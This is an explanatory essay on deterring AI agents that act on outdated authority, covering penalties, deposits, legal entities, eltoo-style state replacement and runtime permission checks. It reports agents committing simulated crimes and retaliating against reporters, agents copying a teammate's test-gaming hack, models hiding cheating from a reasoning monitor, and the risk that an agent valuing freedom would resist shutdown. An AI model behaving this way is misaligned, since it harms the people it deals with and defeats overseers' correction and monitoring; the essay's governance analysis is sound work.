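In the third study, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Punished agents typically committed another crime on their next turn, a median of one game hour later. Only eight sanctions were not followed by another crime by the same agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

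### Why the sanctions failed to stop Anchor

By the researchers' rough estimate, agents still gained from crime on average, so these results don't show that sanctions fail to deter AI agents. Intimidation earned 80 Influence, and a successful report took 210 from the offender. Agents reported about 33% of crimes, so the average penalty per crime was about 69 (0.33 × 210) even with certain proof, and about 34 with witnesses.

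At that reporting rate, the penalty would have had to be at least 242 to make intimidation unprofitable with the signed record, and about 500 with witnesses. With the penalty at 210, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes with the signed record, or 78% with witnesses, to make it unprofitable. The study therefore didn't test a penalty large enough to deter an agent that was trying to maximise its Influence.

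A larger penalty might not have stopped Anchor either. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Anchor also may not have been motivated by Influence. When the researchers turned off the effects of Influence in part of the second study, crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three.

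The other nine agents may have been easier to deter. In the second study, their crimes fell from 39 with no enforcement to 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record, while Anchor's rose from 152 to about 250. In the third study, they committed 28 crimes with witnesses and 11 with the signed record. They received only three sanctions for those 39 crimes, so being punished can hardly explain the difference. They may have been responding to their instructions, which said that a reported crime "is always proven" in one condition and "may be proven" in the other.

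Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of announcing it. The number of crimes also varied greatly between runs, from 2 to 123 in one condition, so the pattern could be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the idea that the threat of a penalty influences some agents but not one whose instructions reward the offence. The obvious remedy was to rewrite Anchor's profile, which an operator could have done in minutes but nobody in the town could do.

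### When the judge is dishonest

The first three studies relied on an honest central program to check actions and judge reports. In the fourth, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. All crimes were supposed to be refused, and any that got through could be reported. While the host was honest, there were no crimes.

The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against agents of the other organisations. Anchor, which belonged to the host, committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints from other agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, so innocent agents received 55 sanctions.

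In another condition, each organisation kept its own copy of the record. An action took effect only if the other organisations accepted it, and no organisation could judge a complaint against its own agents. The host tried the same cheats, but no crime took place and no false report succeeded. The researchers say this follows almost directly from the rules, so it demonstrates the design but is little evidence of how the agents behave. The agents' reactions were less predictable. Under the cheating host, agents of the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents from the town.

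A deposit scheme has the same weakness if the operator, or a company allied with it, keeps the only record and decides claims. The operator could then protect its own deposit and take those of competitors. Recourse avoids part of this problem by sending claims to arbitration when only the operator's software has signed the evidence.

### Whether punishing one agent restrains others

An operator running many copies of an agent might hope that penalising one will discourage the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how AI agents react when a teammate cheats. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to report any task they could not complete.

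Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, 96% cheated after seeing a shared record that marked a teammate's cheat as accepted. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68% still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them then cheated.

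One explanation is that the record still showed the agents how to cheat, since every honest program failed the faulty test and the teammate's program passed it. The notice about the audit also combined two pieces of news, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the penalty. The notice also didn't warn the agents that they would be penalised themselves. In the procurement experiment, by contrast, the models already knew how to break the rule, so they learned only about the risk from news of another company's fine.

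A company that penalises one copy of an agent should therefore tell the other copies about the penalty without showing them how the breach worked. Vaid suggests testing whether cheats would stop spreading if rejected ones were removed from the shared record. Early warnings also helped. In one experiment, an honest teammate's warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 64% to 21%. In another, 82% cheated despite such a warning once the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

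The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

### Training an agent to avoid penalties

Losing a deposit doesn't change the model that the agent runs on unless someone trains the model on the breach, which an operator that rents its model from another company may be unable to do. But a habit learned in training survives when an operator restores the agent from an earlier snapshot, as long as the restored agent runs on the retrained model. A warning in the agent's memory is lost if it was written after the snapshot.

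Training can change behaviour a great deal. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of an incident in which an AI model attacked a real software project during a security test. That model began the attack in 83% of replays, and newer models from the same developer did so in 0% to 13%.

Controlling what a model learns from a penalty is harder. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare the problem to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but assumes the bedroom is allowed. Similarly, an agent penalised for exceeding one spending limit might learn to avoid that amount rather than to look up the current limit.

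The purchasing agent might also learn to hide breaches. Vaid cites research by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised models when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. If training reduced the share of the purchasing agent's breaches that the company caught from 60% to 30%, the deposit needed to deter the operator would double from $5,000 to $10,000.

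### Whether agents should care about money

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment could deter them. Kolt warns that developers' attempts to make agents care about these things could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's. If it valued its freedom, it would have a reason to resist being shut down, which is one of the main ways to stop it from doing harm.

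Kolt also points out that penalties address motivation, whereas AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence. The same objection applies to a restored purchasing agent, which exceeds its new limit because it has no record of that limit.

Arbel and colleagues are more optimistic about incentives. They think an agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, even if it doesn't value money for its own sake. A competent agent therefore has a reason to avoid a breach if it knows it would lose those resources. This argument is weaker for an agent that will finish its task before the penalty takes effect.

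The procurement experiment suggests a way to avoid Kolt's dangers. The company would have paid the fines, yet some models still took them into account, apparently because their job was to save the company money. An agent can therefore respond to a penalty on its operator even if it has no money of its own. But such an agent may also share its operator's interest in a profitable breach.

### The case for charging the operator

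The operator controls much of what determines whether an agent obeys, including its model and instructions. In Okamoto and colleagues' main tests, average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, so switching models could prevent many breaches. When employees pressed Grok 4.1 Fast to ignore the rule, telling it to follow the law regardless of their requests raised its compliance by an average of 76 percentage points. An operator that stands to lose a deposit has a reason to make such changes.

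Current law also suggests that people and companies should bear the penalties. O'Keefe (2025) explains in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law imposes duties on persons. AI agents are not persons, so it is unclear how one could break the law.

But the operator isn't always the party most responsible. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes a trading task in which eight models followed the rules until the researchers raised the target beyond what lawful trades could achieve. The average violation rate then went from zero to 87.5%, but it stayed at zero in a comparison where the target didn't rise. If the company that hired the purchasing agent had set a target the agent couldn't meet with $1,000 orders, the company should arguably bear part of the loss.

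Arbel and colleagues argue that penalizing only people will not be enough, because an operator can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart may have had no way to prevent it, but the employee could have chosen not to do it, so the law needs to be able to punish the employee as well. With superseded authority, the operator is often better placed than the agent to prevent the breach, because it may know that it has restored the agent from an old snapshot when the agent does not.

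The operator's last resort is to withdraw the agent. Kolt notes that this can be expensive if important work depends on the agent, and difficult if the agent can resist. The operator will stop using an agent that keeps causing breaches only if the penalty outweighs the expense and difficulty of withdrawing it.

### Operators that cannot pay

Suing an operator after a breach is pointless if it has no money. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof", and the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this weakens the incentives that liability is meant to create. If a court awards L but the operator's assets are worth only W, the operator loses the smaller of the two. A breach that gains g is therefore unprofitable only if

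p × min(L, W) ≥ g.

Suppose the purchasing agent's operator has assets of $2,000 and a 60% chance of being caught. A breach would earn it $3,000 and cost it at most $1,200 on average in penalties. Raising the award from $5,000 to $5 million would not increase that average, because the operator can't pay more than it has.

Limited assets also discourage precautions. Suppose a $500 safety check would remove a 1% chance of an accident that costs the company $100,000. The check is worth making because it prevents an average loss of $1,000. But an operator with only $20,000 can't lose more than that, so the risk costs it an average of $200, and it saves money by skipping the check. A wealthy operator can put itself in the same position by running the agent through a separate company with few assets.

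A deposit solves this problem up to the amount locked, because the operator has to produce the money before the agent starts work. The funding output does the same in Lightning. However, requiring a deposit excludes honest operators that can't raise the money.

### Agents that are hard to trace or count

A company that holds a deposit from a known operator knows whom to charge. Without a deposit, it may struggle even to identify the agents involved. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user who lets an agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no one can determine which agent approved the connection or on whose behalf.

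Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible person. "Thick" identification divides AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision. They illustrate why thick identification is needed with twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, one can accept the punishment while the other carries on, so both must be punished.

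Copies of the purchasing agent might resemble the second pair of twins. If ten copies all want the orders to go through, fining one and leaving the other nine running would achieve little. If the operator is charged instead, no one has to decide whether the copies are one agent or ten, so thin identification is enough. Thick identification is needed only if the penalty is meant to influence the agents directly.

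Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new legal entity that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and it would need a unique digital certificate to take any legally valid action. Its founders would have to disclose the owners, and any change of ownership would go on public record (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, 2026). A victim could then trace an action to the people behind it and claim the A-corp's assets.

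Arbel and colleagues argue that the agents in charge would have a reason to protect those assets and would therefore share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals and would respond to the threat of liability.

This depends on agents wanting to keep control of resources, which is close to the motive that Kolt warns against creating. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would be useful mainly for crime. An A-corp could also be judgment-proof unless the law required it to hold a minimum amount of money. And its managers could give other agents limited permissions, so an agent restored from an old snapshot might still hold a permission that the managers had since withdrawn.

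## Could the old authority be made unusable instead?

Lightning's penalty leaves an old state valid but makes it costly to publish. The alternative is to make the attempt fail, so that a party who publishes an old state still receives only what the latest one gives them. Bitcoin developers have designed a payment channel that works this way. Services that AI agents use can often do something similar by checking whether an agent's authority is current.

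### How a later state replaces an earlier one

*eltoo*, a 2018 paper by Decker, Russell and Osuntokun, describes such a channel. In this design, now also called LN-Symmetry, the states are numbered and both parties sign two transactions for each one. The update transaction moves the channel's money into a new output. The settlement transaction then pays the money out as that state prescribes, but only after a delay. During the delay, any update transaction with a higher number can spend the output.

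In the earlier channel of 10 units, Alice had 9 in state 1 and has 1 in state 2. If the delay is a day and she tries to collect the 9, this happens:

1. Alice publishes update 1, which moves the 10 units into a new output.
2. Settlement 1, which would pay her 9, has to wait a day.
3. Bob notices and publishes update 2, which spends that output immediately and moves the 10 units into another one.
4. Settlement 1 is now void, because the output it needed has gone.
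5. A day later, settlement 2 pays 1 unit to Alice and 9 to Bob.

Alice can't use update 1 again, because the output of update 2 accepts only updates numbered 3 or higher, and none exists. Core Lightning's *eltoo* compares the blockchain to a court that waits for more recent evidence and then rules on the last state it heard.

Bitcoin's existing time-lock instruction can compare state numbers and reject any that are too low. The design stores these numbers in the field for absolute time locks, where a past date causes no delay, so about a billion past dates are available as state numbers.

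The scheme still needs a signature that works on more than one output, because Bob doesn't know in advance which old update Alice will publish, and update 2 has to be able to spend the output of any of them. An ordinary Bitcoin signature covers the identity of the output being spent, so Bob would need a different signature for each old update. Decker and colleagues proposed a signature that leaves this identity out, which lets Bob attach update 2 to whichever one Alice has published. Settlement transactions use different keys for each state, so Alice can't attach settlement 1 to the output of update 2.

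### What this gains for nodes that lose records

Bitcoin Optech's *Eltoo* explains that under this design, publishing an old state by mistake costs only the transaction fees, so restoring a node from a backup is less dangerous. The nodes that forfeited 3.18 bitcoin in autumn 2026 would have lost only fees if the other party had replaced each old state with the latest one.

In LN-Symmetry, both parties hold the same transactions, and each needs to keep only the latest pair and no secrets for older states. An intruder who steals old backups can't use them to make their owner forfeit a balance.

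The design also works for more than two parties, because nobody has to decide who loses money when someone cheats. Decker and colleagues calculated that one of Bitcoin's script formats could fit seven participants and a larger one could fit 150, though fees would be high. Combining everyone's signatures into one would remove the limit.

### What deterrence it gives up

A thief who fails also loses only fees. Let a and b again be Alice's current and old balances, p the probability that Bob responds in time, and c the extra fees that her attempt costs. If Bob responds, she still receives a, so cheating is unprofitable only if

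(1 − p)(b − a) ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/(b − a).

The table compares this with Lightning's penalty in a channel of 10 units, with c set at 0.01. The penalty column leaves out fees, which would barely change it.

| Alice's current balance | Her old balance | Breaches Bob can miss under the penalty | Breaches Bob can miss under replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 80% | 1% |
| 1 | 9 | 11% | 0.13% |
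| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% | 0.10% |

The penalty deters Alice most when she still has a large balance to lose, so that is when replacement gives up the most deterrence. Bob also has to pay a fee on his own update, so Alice can cost him money even if her attempt fails.

Bob therefore still needs to watch the blockchain, arguably even more than before. Decker and colleagues note that replacement, like Lightning's penalty, works only if someone detects the old state and gets a response into a block before the delay ends.

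Developers disagree about whether this is a fair exchange. Decker's *Eltoo* slides list "No penalty" as both an advantage and a disadvantage. The *LN-Symmetry Project Recap*, which describes a research version of the software, expresses growing doubt about penalties. It also reports that payments in progress need even longer time limits than expected. A channel can combine the two approaches. Bitcoin Optech notes that LN-Symmetry works with a penalty added, and that a variant called Daric lets the parties adjust the penalty's size.

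### When lost records still cost money

Records are still needed even when restores are safe. Towns (2021), in *Impact of eltoo loss of state*, considered a node, Bob, that forwards payments from Alice to Carol. Bob's node crashes and resumes from an old backup, and Alice and Carol publish the latest states of their channels with him. Carol collects her payment from Bob, but Bob can't collect the matching payment from Alice because he lost the signatures for the latest state in the crash. Alice gets a refund, and Bob has paid Carol out of his own money.

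Nobody has cheated here, and a penalty would not have helped. Towns recommended that nodes send each other the latest state whenever they reconnect. A restored node could check the signatures and adopt any state newer than its own. This is safer than it would be in Lightning because both parties hold the same transactions. To address the remaining risk, Towns suggested capping the total value of payments a node forwards at any one time.

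The other party might still withhold the latest state. Towns proposes calculating state numbers from the clock, by multiplying the seconds since the channel opened by the maximum number of updates allowed per second. The first new state after a restore then has a higher number than any state the other party could be hiding, so it replaces them all. At ten updates a second, a billion numbers would last about three years. A company that has lost its record of an agent's grants could likewise number the next grant by date and time, instead of guessing a number that is high enough.

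### The change that Bitcoin needs

LN-Symmetry can't run on Bitcoin today because Bitcoin doesn't support signatures that leave out the identity of the output being spent. Adding them requires a soft fork, which tightens the rules in a way that older nodes can still accept.

Developers have proposed several ways to do it. An earlier proposal, BIP 118, would add the new kind of signature directly. *Taproot-native (Re)bindable Transactions* (BIP 448; Sanders, Poinsot and Roose, 2026) instead combines three small instructions. One lets an output specify the exact transaction that must spend it, another checks a signature on any message, and the third saves space. Together, the first two let the parties sign a description of a transaction that doesn't mention which output it spends. BIP 448 was still a draft in August 2026 and leaves the method of activation for later.

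*LNHANCE a soft-fork package* (moonsettler, 2025) proposes a rival package that shares two of these instructions but uses an older one, CTV, to specify the spending transaction. CTV has come closest to activation of all these proposals. *The first real soft-fork fight since Taproot* (Stacked, 2026) reports that miners could signal support for CTV from March 2026, that 90% of them must do so, and that it could not take effect before May 2027. But CTV alone would not be enough for LN-Symmetry, which also needs the instruction that checks signatures on messages.

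Bitcoin's next soft fork probably won't add what LN-Symmetry needs. According to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin BIP-54 Consensus Cleanup Soft Fork Plan* (2026), the network has not had a soft fork since November 2021. The developer Matt Corallo sees an 80% chance that the next one will be BIP 54, which he co-wrote. BIP 54 fixes four old flaws and adds nothing that LN-Symmetry needs. Developers surveyed at a conference gave expected dates for it ranging from September 2027 to 2028 or later.

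For now, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Eltoo*, such channels exist only in research software and on test networks. *Eltoo / LN-Symmetry on Inquisition Signet* (aaron.recompile, April 2026) reports a chain of three updates that took six transactions on a test network with BIP 118 and CTV enabled.

### Four ways to refuse an old grant

A supplier or payment service that deals with AI agents can set its own rules for accepting requests, so it doesn't have to wait for a change to Bitcoin. It has several ways to reject the purchasing agent's old grant 6, which allowed orders of up to $10,000, in favour of grant 7, which allows up to $1,000.

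The most direct way to make old authority unusable is to look up every grant in the company's current list before accepting an order. It then doesn't matter what the agent remembers or how many copies there are, because every copy is checked against the same list. The approval service that Zheng and colleagues tested refused every reused approval once it kept such a record.

Grants can also expire, because a service, unlike Bitcoin's nodes, can reject a credential after a certain time. If the company issues grants that last an hour, an agent restored from yesterday's snapshot has an expired credential and must request a new one, which carries the $1,000 limit. The company's server needs to be available only once an hour instead of for every order. But the old grant remains usable until it expires.

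The longer that period is, the larger the deposit must be. Suppose the operator can place one large order an hour, each worth $3,000 in commission, and the company has a 60% chance of catching the whole series. With one-hour grants, the operator can place one unauthorised order after a cut, and a deposit of $5,000 deters it. With eight-hour grants, it can place eight, which would earn $24,000 and require a deposit of $40,000. Expiry also determines when the operator can get its deposit back, because no supplier will honour an expired grant.

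A third method, the closest to LN-Symmetry, is to number the grants. Each supplier remembers the highest grant number it has seen and refuses anything lower. It doesn't have to contact the company, but it can refuse grant 6 only if it has already seen grant 7. All LN-Symmetry updates go to one blockchain, whereas here the operator can look for a supplier that hasn't seen grant 7. If notice of grant 7 reaches each of ten suppliers independently with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one still accepts grant 6 is about 40%.

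The fourth method protects software on the operator's own machine. Suppose the company requires every order to carry a signature from a program that enforces the limit, but the operator runs that program and could restore it to an earlier state. To prevent this, the program can use a counter, built into some computer chips, that can only increase. Each time its state changes, the program raises the counter and saves the new value with the state. When it restarts, it will not run if the saved value is lower than the counter.

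If the machine crashes after raising the counter but before saving the state, no saved state matches the counter and the program is locked out permanently. Memoir, a 2011 design by Parno and colleagues, avoids this by saving each request first and keeping a running hash of all requests in protected memory. After a crash, the program repeats the last request from the previous state and arrives at the same result. This suits a program that always responds to a request in the same way, but a language model may choose differently the second time, so the protected part should be the signing program and not the agent.

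Counters in chips are also slow, and frequent use wears them out. ROTE, a 2017 design by Matetic and colleagues, has a group of machines keep each other's counters in protected memory, so an attacker would have to reset all of them to restore an old state unnoticed. Neither design guarantees that the program has received grant 7. A counter shows that the program is in the latest state it has reached, but an operator can keep it at grant 6 by never delivering the new grant. The company could prevent that by making grants expire as well.

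### Two systems that keep authority outside the snapshot

Two designs from 2026 build this kind of refusal into the software that runs agents. In both, an agent's memory of what it was allowed to do does not affect what it is allowed to do now.

*Agent libOS* checks an agent's permissions each time the agent tries to affect something outside itself, and again immediately before the action. When an operator forks an agent from a saved copy, the system compares the permissions in the copy with those in force now. It removes any that have since been revoked or expired, and any that allowed only a limited number of uses. The fork draws on the parent's current budget instead of restoring the old one. Revocations also override whatever a restore brings back.

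The system also doesn't resend a request if it crashes after sending it and can't determine whether the request succeeded. It treats a single-use release as used in that case. In the system's main tests, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects or wrongful refusals. Those tests show that the checks work as designed on tasks the developer chose, but they don't measure how an agent would perform in an ordinary company.

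*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that stores everything about an agent in Git, the version-control software. An operator can rewind an agent to an earlier turn or fork a new one from any point in its history. The fork inherits the conversation up to that point, but its grant is no wider than the original agent's. L3M stores grants separately from the conversation, where agents can't write to them, so an outdated limit in the conversation can't widen the grant.

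Eisenach and colleagues give the example of a project file that tells an agent it may publish changes to the main version of the code. The model may believe the file and try, but the attempt fails because the agent's grant doesn't allow it. A restored purchasing agent that still believes its limit is $10,000 is in a similar position.

In L3M, a parent agent also lends each child part of its own budget of language model calls, so the whole group can't make more calls than the original agent was given. Eisenach and colleagues wrote the system in Lean, a language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when it starts, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. The proof about budgets covers only a single round of lending, and they did not prove that all the checks together make the system safe.

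Neither system can undo effects outside it. L3M can restore an agent's files, but it can't recall a web request or a change that the agent has sent to another server. Both systems also depend on the honesty of whoever runs them. An administrator with access to *Agent libOS*'s database can alter its records. In L3M, an agent with unrestricted access to the machine could change its own grant with one command, and only a review of that command could prevent this. These designs therefore protect an honest operator from its own restores and from agents that misbehave. They protect the company from a dishonest operator only if the company, or someone it trusts, runs them.

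### When the check itself fails

Refusing an old grant depends on a checker that is reachable whenever the agent acts. If a supplier asks whether grant 6 is current and gets no answer, it risks either blocking a valid order or accepting one made under an outdated grant.

Web browsers have faced this choice for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the organisation that issued it can revoke before it expires, for example after a theft. Browsers could ask the issuer whether each certificate is still valid, but the issuer's server doesn't always reply. In 2018, about 1.7% of test requests failed to get through and roughly another 2% received an unusable answer. Blocking every affected site would have annoyed users, so browsers generally let the connection through. But an attacker who can present a stolen certificate can usually block the query too, and the browser will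 then generally accept the certificate even if it has been revoked.

In the purchasing example, suppose an authorised order is worth $300 to the company, an unauthorised one costs it $6,000, and 100 out of 10,000 orders use the old grant. If 1% of checks fail at random, about 99 authorised orders and 1 unauthorised one go unchecked. Accepting them all gains $29,700 and loses $6,000, so the supplier should accept unchecked orders. But if the operator can make the check fail whenever it uses the old grant, perhaps by overloading the company's server, all 100 unauthorised orders go unchecked. Accepting unchecked orders would then lose $600,000 for the same gain, so the supplier should block them.

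A supplier can avoid some of this by fetching the information in advance. Since 2025 the desktop version of Firefox has downloaded a compressed list of revoked certificates, so it can reject one without an online check at that moment, though the list may be some hours old. A company with a few dozen agents could send all its suppliers a complete list of current grants every few minutes. When the list is out of date, a supplier could accept small orders and hold large ones until it has a new copy.

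A checker can be dishonest as well as unreachable. In the simulated town described above, refusing every crime worked until the organisation hosting the platform began to let its own agents through. If the operator ran the list of grants, it could mark grant 6 as current. If the company ran the list, it could cancel an order after the fact and claim that the agent had never had authority. A public log of signed grants would let each side check the other, but would not force either to act on its contents.

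### Where a penalty still adds something

An agent can complete some acts before anyone can block them. It might tell a supplier the most the company will pay, or promise a delivery date in an email. No server approves each sentence, so the supplier will have read the message by the time someone compares it with the current grant. A deposit can at least make the operator pay for such an act afterward.

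In other cases the parties share no checker. Agents from different companies may meet on a public marketplace where each company has its own list and nobody has to consult it. A shared checker requires everyone to agree on who runs it, whereas a deposit requires only the operator, the company and some way to judge the evidence.

A penalty also helps where checks sometimes miss an unauthorised order. If a refused attempt costs nothing, the operator can keep trying until one succeeds. The required deposit is therefore still g/p however good the check is, where g is the operator's gain if the order goes through and p is the probability that the company then catches it. In the example, that is $5,000. LN-Symmetry has the same weakness, since a failed attempt costs only fees.

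Suppose instead that the operator forfeits the deposit for refused attempts too, which is easy to enforce because the checker has the signed order in front of it. The breach is then unprofitable if

(1 − r)g ≤ rD + (1 − r)pD, or equivalently D ≥ (1 − r)g/(r + (1 − r)p).

A check that refuses nine out of ten unauthorised orders lowers the deposit from $5,000 to about $310. An operator whose agent used the old grant by accident would also lose $310, which is tolerable for an honest mistake and gives the operator some reason to refresh the agent's permissions after a restore. The smaller deposit would not compensate the company for the rare order that gets through.

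### Both approaches applied to the purchasing agent

The table shows what happens after the cut if the company relies only on a check of current grants, or only on a $5,000 deposit that the operator forfeits when the company catches a completed breach.

| Situation | Check alone | Deposit alone |
|---|---|---|
| The operator restores the agent by accident | The order fails, and the agent can look up the new limit | The order goes through, and the operator may lose $5,000 |
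| The operator uses grant 6 deliberately | The order fails, but the operator can try another supplier | The order goes through if the operator tries, but it gains nothing on average |
| Ten copies order at once | All ten orders fail | The operator profits, because ten commissions exceed one deposit |
| A supplier never checks grants | The order goes through at no cost to the operator | The operator risks the deposit |
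| The checker is unreachable | The supplier has to block or accept | Nothing changes |
| The company restores an old backup | Its list may show grant 6 as current | It may have lost the proof it needs |

The check works better than a deposit against accidents and copies, where a deposit is weakest. It also prevents the loss instead of compensating the company later. For orders that go through the company's own payment service, it therefore makes sense to have that service enforce the $1,000 limit and to issue grants that expire within hours.

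The deposit matters most for suppliers that ship on credit. One may accept a $10,000 order from an agent it has dealt with before, send the goods and invoice the company a month later. The payment service can refuse to pay the invoice, but the company may still owe the money if it hasn't told the supplier about the cut. The company can't warn suppliers it doesn't know about, so for those it has to rely on the operator's fear of losing the deposit. The deposit should therefore stay locked until the last invoice could have arrived.
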